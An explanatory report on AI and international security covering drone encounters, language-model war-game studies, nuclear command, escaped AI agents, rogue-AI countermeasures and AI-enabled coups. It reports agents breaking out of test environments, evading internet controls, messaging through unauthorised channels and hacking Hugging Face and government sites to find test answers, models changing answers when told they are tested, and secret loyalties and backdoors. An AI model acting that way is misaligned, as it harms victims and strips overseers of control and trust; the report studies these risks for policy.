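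| 5 seconds | B's drone descends and switches on its targeting radar | Preparation for an attack |
| 8 seconds | A's boat jams the radar, as its rules on self-protection allow | An attack on B's sensors |
| 12 seconds | B's other drones spread out, and its missile battery on shore starts tracking the boat | A coordinated attack |
| 20 seconds | A's boat shoots down the nearest drone | The start of hostilities |
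| 25 seconds | B's drones sink the boat | The start of hostilities |
| 3 minutes | Duty officers on both sides call their ministries | |

Nobody ordered a fight, and no weapon malfunctioned. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but the officers who wrote A's rules did not know B's. Each ministry's own sensors now show the other side making the first hostile move.

No one has died yet, so the leaders can still stop. But suppose A's software estimates that B's missile battery will fire within two minutes and recommends destroying it. If A's officers agree, they will probably kill the battery's crew. If the battery can also fire nuclear missiles, B may fear that A is trying to disarm it.

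Small changes to the rules could have ended the encounter sooner. A's boat could have retreated when the radar locked on, or waited for an officer's permission to fire. The two countries could also have agreed in advance on how uncrewed vehicles should behave when they meet. Without such precautions, even very reliable machines could end up shooting if they met often enough. If the two forces met 20 times a day and only one meeting in 100,000 ended in shooting, the chance of at least one shooting in a year would be about 7 per cent.

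### Why machines might make crises safer

The best argument for autonomous forces is that an uncrewed boat like A's can wait until it is hit before firing. The captain of a crewed ship may fire first because waiting could cost sailors their lives.

Losing a drone is also easier to accept than losing a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In experimental war games published by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg in 2022, players likewise responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. However, governments may also send drones on missions too risky for pilots, which would lead to more confrontations, though each would be less likely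 to start a war.

People also judge poorly under stress. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. AI does not get tired or frightened, and it can compare far more reports than a team of analysts can. Rendall and colleagues accept that it could reduce wars caused by misperception and help states monitor arms-control agreements.

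They also explain why it might not. AI learns partly from human records, so it can pick up human biases, and it may miss things people grasp intuitively. They cite Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London and has argued that an AI built to assume a rational opponent might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

AI in weapons and command can make crises more or less dangerous, depending heavily on the rules that armed forces give their machines. For example, an uncrewed boat gives leaders more time if it must hold fire until it is hit, but less if it is allowed to shoot first.

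### From the first language-model war games to Payne's nuclear crises

Most tests of how AI handles a crisis have used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Armed forces are starting to use these models for analysis and planning, but few people propose putting them in command.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of the same model play eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each, and scored every action on a scale from minus 2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

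All five models escalated at the start, even in the scenario with no initial conflict, and all built up their armed forces. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in that scenario rose from 10 to 26. It used nuclear weapons in about 0.2 per cent of its actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions. These models are now very old, but the experiment set the pattern for later experiments.

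The previous study had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (*Human vs. Machine*, 2024) recruited 214 national-security experts in 48 teams to advise an American president in a simulated crisis near Taiwan. In the game, an AI-enabled weapon then misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, each simulating the discussion among a team of advisers.

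Of the 21 actions open to both humans and models, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, but the newer GPT-4o did so for only nine. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, while the two newer ones more often let the AI weapon select targets. The simulated advisers hardly disagreed with one another, and giving them extreme traits, such as "pacifist" or "aggressive sociopath", did not significantly change the results. The human results are also worrying, because the experts' choices did not differ significantly according to how accurate they were told the weapon was.

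In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that such findings are a poor reason to restrict the technology. They ran a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game, using one small model with little safety training. When they told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random reduced the score by up to 48 per cent. The scores still rose somewhat over the 14 days, and the researchers did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims.

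*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a much more demanding contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and occasionally a simulated accident made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

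At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a time limit, compared with 17 per cent of its games without one. In one game with a time limit, it chose what it described as a strictly limited nuclear campaign against military targets, but an accident turned the campaign into all-out war. In such cases the opponent saw only the action and could not tell that it was an accident. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice through accidents and once because Gemini chose it.

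Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other details. In some scenarios, a leader also learned that the opportunity might never return, and all the games rewarded winning. The games are well suited to studying how models behave under pressure, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often models would recommend nuclear weapons in ordinary staff work.

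### What the games show about real commands

A newer and much larger test produced less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios were crises in which a model had to recommend a course of action to a nuclear-armed country. In these crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and actual use in less than 2 per cent.

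This contradicts Payne's 95 per cent figure less than it seems to. His figure is the share of games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon at any point, and each game involved about 31 choices. If each choice independently carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the deadlines, the ruthless opponents and the different range of options. A model that seems restrained in a single answer could still be dangerous if an armed force consulted it throughout a long crisis.

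The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and in the crisis scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

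A model's willingness to start a war may depend as much on whether it believes it is being tested as on the scenario. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war. Half the time, he added a sentence telling them that this was a test of their alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score dropped. The chance of winning was the most important factor for 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian deaths were the most important for 12 with it. An army that relied on an obvious safety test could therefore buy a model that is more willing to start a war than the test suggested.

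These experiments expose unreliable behaviour well, but they cannot show how likely a real war is. In a real command, many people can object, seek more information or call an ally. A military would also give a model its own documents, instructions and limits, any of which could change the model's advice. Of these researchers, only Lamparth and colleagues ran the same test on people. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether a model that recommends a nuclear threat in 15 per cent of cases is more dangerous than the staff it would assist.

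### The debate on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before development and again before the armed forces use it. Some defensive systems are exempt from these reviews, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was also partly about how much autonomy the military should have.

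Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. In November 2026, its members met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

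As a compromise, the members agreed that a group of government experts will draw up an international instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

The countries on each side have different reasons:

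- The United States prefers national policies and voluntary commitments. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed its 2023 political declaration on military AI by October 2024. The declaration urges them to train personnel to resist automation bias.
- Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. Its procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings in Geneva, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.
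- China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it listed the features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody could stop it after launch and that it could teach itself to do more than people expected. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to weapons with all these features would constrain hardly anyone.
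- Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal negotiations on a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Ukraine, which uses drones heavily against Russia, was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding agreement, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as the countries that banned landmines did in 1997. The Greek site InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for this. Such a treaty could be stricter, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join, as the United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine ban.

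Even a strong treaty might do little to prevent an accidental war. The campaign for one mainly aims to protect civilians and soldiers from machines that choose whom to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. The boats and drones at the reef targeted only machines and behaved predictably under their rules, so both could be legal under such a ban. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because a software update can turn a drone that needs an operator into one that does not.

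### Human control over nuclear launch

Governments find it easier to agree that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, a judgment that a machine programmed to act on the warning would not have made. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

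The Soviet Union nevertheless built a partly automatic system, often called the "dead hand", to order retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. In most accounts, a small crew in a bunker would still have made the final decision. The system was meant to be stabilising, because leaders who trust that their country will retaliate even if they are killed have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But a false signal at the wrong moment could have set off a war that nobody had ordered.

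The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have made some form of this commitment: these four plus Russia, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command, although it does not specify that a machine would order the strike.

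The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the warnings and advice that lead up to it. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still depend on an AI that wrongly reported an attack. The American policy of 2022 also required human involvement in actions critical to informing the president and carrying out the order. No country can easily check whether another is keeping such promises, because it would have to inspect some of its rival's most secret computers. The promises are believable mainly because few leaders would want to hand the decision to an AI.

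### Signs that the danger is growing or shrinking

Encounters between uncrewed forces will provide the most direct evidence. If drones and boats from rival states meet thousands of times without firing, or if governments tolerate the occasional loss, the optimists' case will look much stronger. A series of clashes that began before any officer knew about them would support the pessimists. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on how uncrewed vehicles should behave near each other would also be a good sign. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement for their warships in 1972, after several dangerous incidents.

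Armed forces could test whether officers are really in control by inserting known errors into AI recommendations during exercises. If officers approved most of the errors, or had only seconds to review each case, human control would be mostly nominal. The armed forces could also observe how commanders used the time that AI saved them. If commanders used it to check warnings, AI could make a crisis safer.

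Language models should be judged by whether their advice stays the same when they are not told they are being tested. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophic decisions in military use. Greater consistency would help but would not be enough. In the crisis scenarios used by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also the one that most often chose to use nuclear weapons.

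A promise from North Korea to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons would help, and a broader promise that also covered early warning would help more. The clearest sign of growing danger would be a government letting software order a nuclear launch because it no longer expected its leaders to have time to decide. A government might do this if it believed, even wrongly, that a rival's AI could find and destroy its missiles.

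## Emergency action against an AI that has escaped control

An AI that acts on its own may have no government behind it to threaten or bargain with, and even its developers may not know what it is doing. Until 2026 this problem was mostly hypothetical. That year AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into real organisations although nobody had told them to.

### The intrusions of 2026

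The largest known case began when OpenAI relaxed some of the safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisation METR, which investigated at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which joined the attack.

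The agents do not seem to have meant any harm. Fortune (2026) reports that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to the test they were taking. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Hugging Face could hardly have known this while the break-in was under way.

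The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day. It could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs in the weeks before the attack that OpenAI's models were breaking out of their test environments. The outside investigation did not cover those weeks because OpenAI asked METR and its partner Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

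Other incidents took much longer to come to light.

| Target | Date in 2026 | Result | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Breached | Three days, and five more until OpenAI named its own agents |
| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models during misconfigured tests | From April | Breached | At least three months for the earliest |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Attempt failed | 100 days |
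| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Attempts failed | More than three months |

Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, discovered both government cases. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reports that agents looking for school statistics sent the Department of Education's site more than 200,000 requests. When the site blocked them, they tried to break into its database. In Canada, an agent was apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Whoever set these tasks may not have known that the agents would try hacking.

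An OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia and accessed files, according to Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website*.

Governments responded calmly. The day after Transluce contacted the Canadian government, Canada's cyber security centre confirmed that it was investigating, and it soon reported no sign of a breach. In Washington, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) pointed out that a person who had done what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. OpenAI said publicly that the activity on American government sites came mostly from routine tasks that had gone too far, and it paused some of its training. Nobody appears to have treated any of these incidents as a hostile act by the United States. The governments had suffered little damage, though, and two of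 the three were American allies.

### How an accident can look like an attack

An agent that breaks into a computer network uses many of the same methods as a spy. It looks for known flaws, tries stolen passwords and keeps going when one route fails. If OpenAI's agents had spent those three days in July inside a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have traced the intrusion to American computers a week before anyone in the United States could explain it.

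Spies and criminals now use AI agents too, so signs of automation in a cyberattack no longer suggest an accident. In November 2026, reports emerged of a break-in at an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* links the break-in to Artex, a program that uses AI to automate much of a cyberattack. The FBI had warned 11 days earlier that some attackers using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

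A Chinese engineer wrote Artex, but anyone can download it, so its origin is weak evidence of who used it. The attackers' identity was still unclear when the news broke on 24 November. American officials later told the New York Times that hackers linked to China were most likely responsible, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. President Trump played it down, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

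These attacks are becoming common. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that the main American agency for civilian cyber security had dealt with many such incidents by the end of November. Earlier that month, Google blamed Russian-speaking hackers for what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that Google's analysts found such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave many traces. Those traces make an attack easier to detect, but knowing that the hackers speak Russian does not establish which government, if any, was responsible.

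An invented example shows which clues help distinguish an escaped AI from a foreign state. Suppose investigators initially think a state is nine times as likely as an escaped AI to be behind a break-in. They then find that software made every decision. If this is true of all break-ins by escaped AIs and 30 per cent of those by states, the chance that an escaped AI is responsible rises from 10 per cent to only 27 per cent. Next they learn that the intruder ignored secret files and sought the answers to an AI test. If 60 per cent of escaped AIs would do this but only 5 per cent of state hackers, the chance rises to 82 per cent.

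The target of an attack can be better evidence than the method of whether an AI is behind it. The agents of 2026 were fairly easy to recognise because they sought information about Canadian divorces before the First World War, which few intelligence services would want. An AI that sought money, computing power or a way to avoid being switched off would go after the same things as a thief or a spy, so investigators would lose their best clue.

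The developer usually has better evidence than the victim because it can check its own records. OpenAI identified its agents within about a week of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce, working from outside, thought the Canadian attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but was not confident enough to blame the company. Governments therefore need AI companies to report escapes to them quickly, including embarrassing ones, so that they can avoid mistaken retaliation. Without these reports, Washington would also have little to share through the US-China incident channel.

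### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND has tested how American officials might act before they know who attacked them. Smith, Predd and colleagues ran a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" four times over two months starting in spring 2025, in the same series as Two Moonshots. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One of the four groups consisted entirely of officials.

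The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The participants must advise the president without knowing who is responsible.

All four groups wanted to settle that question first, and in particular whether China was involved, because the best responses were incompatible:

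- If China had done it, participants would consider it an act of war. They would want a forceful response that also headed off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, the United States would want a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI had done it on its own, the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

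If a government wrongly blamed China for an escaped AI and mobilised its forces against China, it would lose the partner it needed most, because it could hardly ask for China's close cooperation at the same time.

Participants also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Uncertainty about this made them favour more aggressive and disruptive measures, whereas uncertainty about the attacker's identity was a reason to wait.

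Whoever was responsible, participants wanted to strengthen the defences of essential services and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could do all this, because they did not know which machines were most at risk and private companies owned most of the systems they wanted to switch off. Some thought off-switches would have to be physical, since an attacker could take over a software one.

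A week later in the scenario, investigators confirm that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they have not communicated with anyone. Every group now considered cooperation with China vital and wished the two governments had set up a back channel for such a crisis. Every group also wanted to strike back at the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons.

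Participants disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Participants also worried that hostile states would exploit the chaos, making it harder to focus fully on the AI. Many concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible once an AI had spread that far.

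The exercise makes it look easier than it would be to establish that an AI was to blame. Participants learned this for certain in the second round, whereas a real government might have to act without being sure. As in Two Moonshots, nobody played the Chinese leaders, who would have to decide whether to believe Washington's explanation.

### Global measures and the harm they would do

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers behind the exercise, considers three drastic measures the United States could take alone and at short notice if an AI had already spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He finds none of them reliable.

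The most destructive option would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics below. This could knock out electricity, communications and computing for enormous numbers of people. Other nuclear powers might take the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Nobody can predict how much this would damage the AI, because many machines would have some protection from the pulse. If the AI survived on protected machines or restored itself from stored copies, people would have crippled the systems they needed to fight it. Vermeer doubts that this would ever be workable.

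Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate its copies. It would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and many factories, and the harm would grow the longer the shutdown lasted. The internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and a clever AI might keep communicating when ordinary users could not. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet to organise the search.

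Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs against the escaped AI. Some would compete with it for computing power, and others would hunt down and delete its copies. This would probably do the least collateral damage, but nobody has shown that it would work. A tightly restricted hunter program might lose to an unrestricted opponent, but loosening its restrictions might let it escape control too. The hunters could have a large advantage in computing power, because their makers could give them whole data centres while the escaped AI had to steal whatever it could find.

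Vermeer suggests governments might combine several of these measures, but thinks even that might fail. He puts more hope in preventing an escape and in planning with other countries beforehand, so that each could act quickly within its own borders.

His pessimism applies only to an AI that has already spread worldwide. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better wherever officials could identify specific targets. Local measures are also much easier to justify when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose an uncontrolled AI would do 100 units of harm, and a measure has a 20 per cent chance of stopping it. Officials should be more than 50 per cent sure that the threat is real before ordering an internet shutdown that does 10 units of harm, but a probability above 0.5 per cent would justify a power cut at one data centre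 that does 0.1 units.

The least disruptive measure is a kill switch at the company that runs the AI. Companies are already building these switches, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers do not know whether they would stop a system designed to evade them. A switch at one company would also not stop copies running elsewhere. A kill switch is most useful in the first hours of an escape, but in the Hugging Face case OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise that its agents were responsible.

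### Why people and an AI might fight

If people could not reliably destroy an escaped AI, they might try to negotiate a settlement with it. In "Will AI and Humanity Go to War?", Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the bargaining theory of war to this case, considering an AI whose abilities are roughly human and whose goals conflict with ours. Fearon identified two obstacles to settlements between states: misjudged strength and unenforceable promises. Goldstein argues that both would be especially serious between people and AI.

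People would have poor information about the AI because its abilities are hard to measure and its intentions are hard to read from its inner workings. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose they dispute something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. People believe they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, so they will not accept less than 0.8. The AI believes it has a 50 per cent chance, so it will not accept less than 0.4. These demands add up to 1.2, so no division can satisfy both. If the AI agreed that its chance was only 10 per cent, it would gain nothing by fighting and a deal would be easy to reach.

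Promises between people and an AI would be hard to trust because the balance of power could change so fast. An AI might sincerely offer to leave people alone, then become far stronger after a software improvement and no longer need the deal. If people broke a promise not to switch it off, no court would hear its complaint. Goldstein adds that states often limit their wars by recognising obvious stopping points, such as a river or a ban on a certain weapon. People and AI have no shared history to help them recognise such points.

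He proposes better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast they grow, AI designed to think more like people, and a role for AI in democratic institutions. The first two would also help governments that fear one another. The last would be far more controversial because it would give political power to the systems people feared.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the case for AI rights

Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, develop the problem further in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024). They argue that people and an AI with conflicting goals would by default face a prisoner's dilemma like that of two countries racing to AGI, except that each side is tempted to attack. People could attack by switching the AI off or retraining it to have different goals, while the AI would attack by permanently taking power from people. The invented payoffs below illustrate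 the dilemma, with the human payoff first.

| | The AI leaves people alone | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides therefore attack and get 1, although both could have had 3.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They aim to protect people, and their argument does not rely on any claim that AI can suffer. They think a right not to be harmed would achieve little on its own. They expect economic rights to let people and AI make many small, profitable deals that courts could enforce, and both sides would lose those profits in a war.

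Suppose this trade is worth 2 to each side as long as there is peace. Mutual restraint is now worth 5 to each side, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by fighting. With these figures, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. So even with trade, each side must convince the other that it will keep the peace.

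The plan could also fail if the AI wanted nothing that people could sell. An AI whose goal required all the world's energy and raw materials would treat any share left to people as a loss. The AI might also become too powerful. If it could expect to gain 10 from a successful attack by taking over the whole economy, an income of 5 from trade would not deter it.

An AI that could copy itself using few resources might find that people used land and energy worth more than their work. Supporters of trade can argue that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others, as a surgeon may hire a typist, but a surgeon cannot copy herself to do the typing. Trade would also let a patient, hostile AI build up wealth legally while it was still weak.

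The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit neither model well. They were trying to do well on a test, and a better-designed test with stronger barriers would have helped more than an offer of property rights. Bargaining becomes relevant if a future AI plans far ahead and cares about its own survival. Even then, people would need to set up working courts and contracts before an escape. An AI that had already seized factories would have little reason to trust a promise of safety, because it would know that people had made the promise under threat and would want to break it as soon as they could.

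## Who gains power when AI becomes a security matter

A government can seize chips, shut down networks or run a secret AI project only if someone has the authority to order it. That authority may outlast the danger that justified it, so a security response could stop a rival or an escaped AI and still leave a few officials or executives in control of the world's most powerful technology.

### How a security response concentrates power

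Secrecy keeps people who might object out of decisions about AI. Most legislators would learn little about a classified AI project, and journalists who found out more might face prosecution. The government can also keep its rules for private companies secret, which makes them hard to challenge for companies that haven't seen them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the largest AI companies in August but kept its rules for frontier models private, which upset smaller laboratories.

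Emergency powers let a leader act without waiting for the legislature, and they tend to last. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later. Some uses of these powers are mild. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. But the same law lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. In an AI crisis, a president could use it to claim much of a laboratory's compute.

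Officials have good reason to limit who can use a model that finds flaws in power grids or helps design pathogens. But the few people who keep access then have a tool for planning, persuasion and hacking that the opposition, the courts and the press lack.

AI could also replace the people whose cooperation a leader now needs. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent special forces to the National Assembly. Their commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. Within three hours of the declaration, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

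Suppose an illegal order needs ten commanders to obey it, and each has a 70 per cent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is less than 3 per cent. If copies of a single AI model do all ten jobs, they will probably make the same choice, so the order's chance of success rises to about 70 per cent. This uniformity could protect a country if the model reliably refused illegal orders. Whether it did would depend heavily on who trained the model and who could change it.

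### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), he first explains how people stage coups without AI, because the argument depends on the fact that plotters have always needed other people's help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think three things could remove that need.

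AI could be made openly loyal to the head of an institution. For example, a president could order that military AI obey him, and officials might approve this as ordinary respect for the chain of command. Unlike a soldier, who swears an oath to the constitution and may go to prison for following an illegal order, an AI system has only the loyalties its developers give it.

Someone who controls a model's training could also give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until a crucial moment and then serves them. If AI did most AI research, a secretly loyal model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to misbehave on a particular cue, for example by writing faulty code, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This makes secret loyalties plausible, although writing faulty code on cue is far simpler than concealing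 a plot for years.

The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI. During an intelligence explosion, the head of an AI lab might have the equivalent of millions of skilled planners, hackers and weapons designers while everyone else still used last year's models.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could help people seize power. If armed forces came to rely on autonomous weapons, plotters could take control of them through a badly designed chain of command, a loyalty secretly built into the weapons, or a cyberattack. A group with a large lead in AI and robotics could instead build its own weapons and overpower the existing army. Or an elected leader could gradually dismantle the checks on their power, using AI to monitor opponents and replace uncooperative civil servants. This last path requires the least new technology and has the most precedents. Elected leaders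 in Venezuela and Turkey, for example, weakened courts and the press without AI.

The safeguards follow from the three risk factors. Developers and governments should agree that AI must refuse to help with a coup, and write this into the models' published rules and government contracts. Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties, and security should be strong enough that even senior staff cannot tamper with a model unnoticed. Armed forces should buy AI from several developers, so that no single developer can disable or direct all their weapons. More than one branch of government should have access to the strongest models.

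A state-run AI project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicts would make these safeguards more necessary and harder to apply. It would have one chain of command, and its secrecy would keep out most auditors. Inspectors with security clearances could do some of the auditing, provided they answered to Congress or the courts as well as the president.

The rule against helping with coups would be difficult to apply when it mattered most. After a disputed election, each candidate might claim to be the lawful president and accuse the other of a coup. An AI that refused to help either could leave the country without a working army, while one that chose between them would be deciding who governed.

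No one has attempted such a coup, and the more dramatic versions would require AI that can do nearly everything soldiers and officials now do. Some readers have asked whether a successful coup would at least show that people can control powerful AI. A commenter on the post answers that the plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use other people to keep it in check, which would make it easier for an AI with its own goals to take power from them.

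### What calling AI a threat to survival allows

Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for the process by which an issue leaves ordinary politics. Ole Wæver introduced the idea and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a leader declares that something valuable, such as a nation, faces a threat to its survival, and asks an audience to accept measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy, conscription or detention without trial. The issue becomes a security matter only if the audience agrees.

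After the attacks of September 2001, the US government secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this in 2013. In 2014, an independent federal board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Al-Qaeda was a real threat, but that did not make every measure taken in response useful. Securitisation theory is useful for asking who gains authority once people believe in a threat, and how people might later take that authority back, but it cannot settle whether the threat is real.

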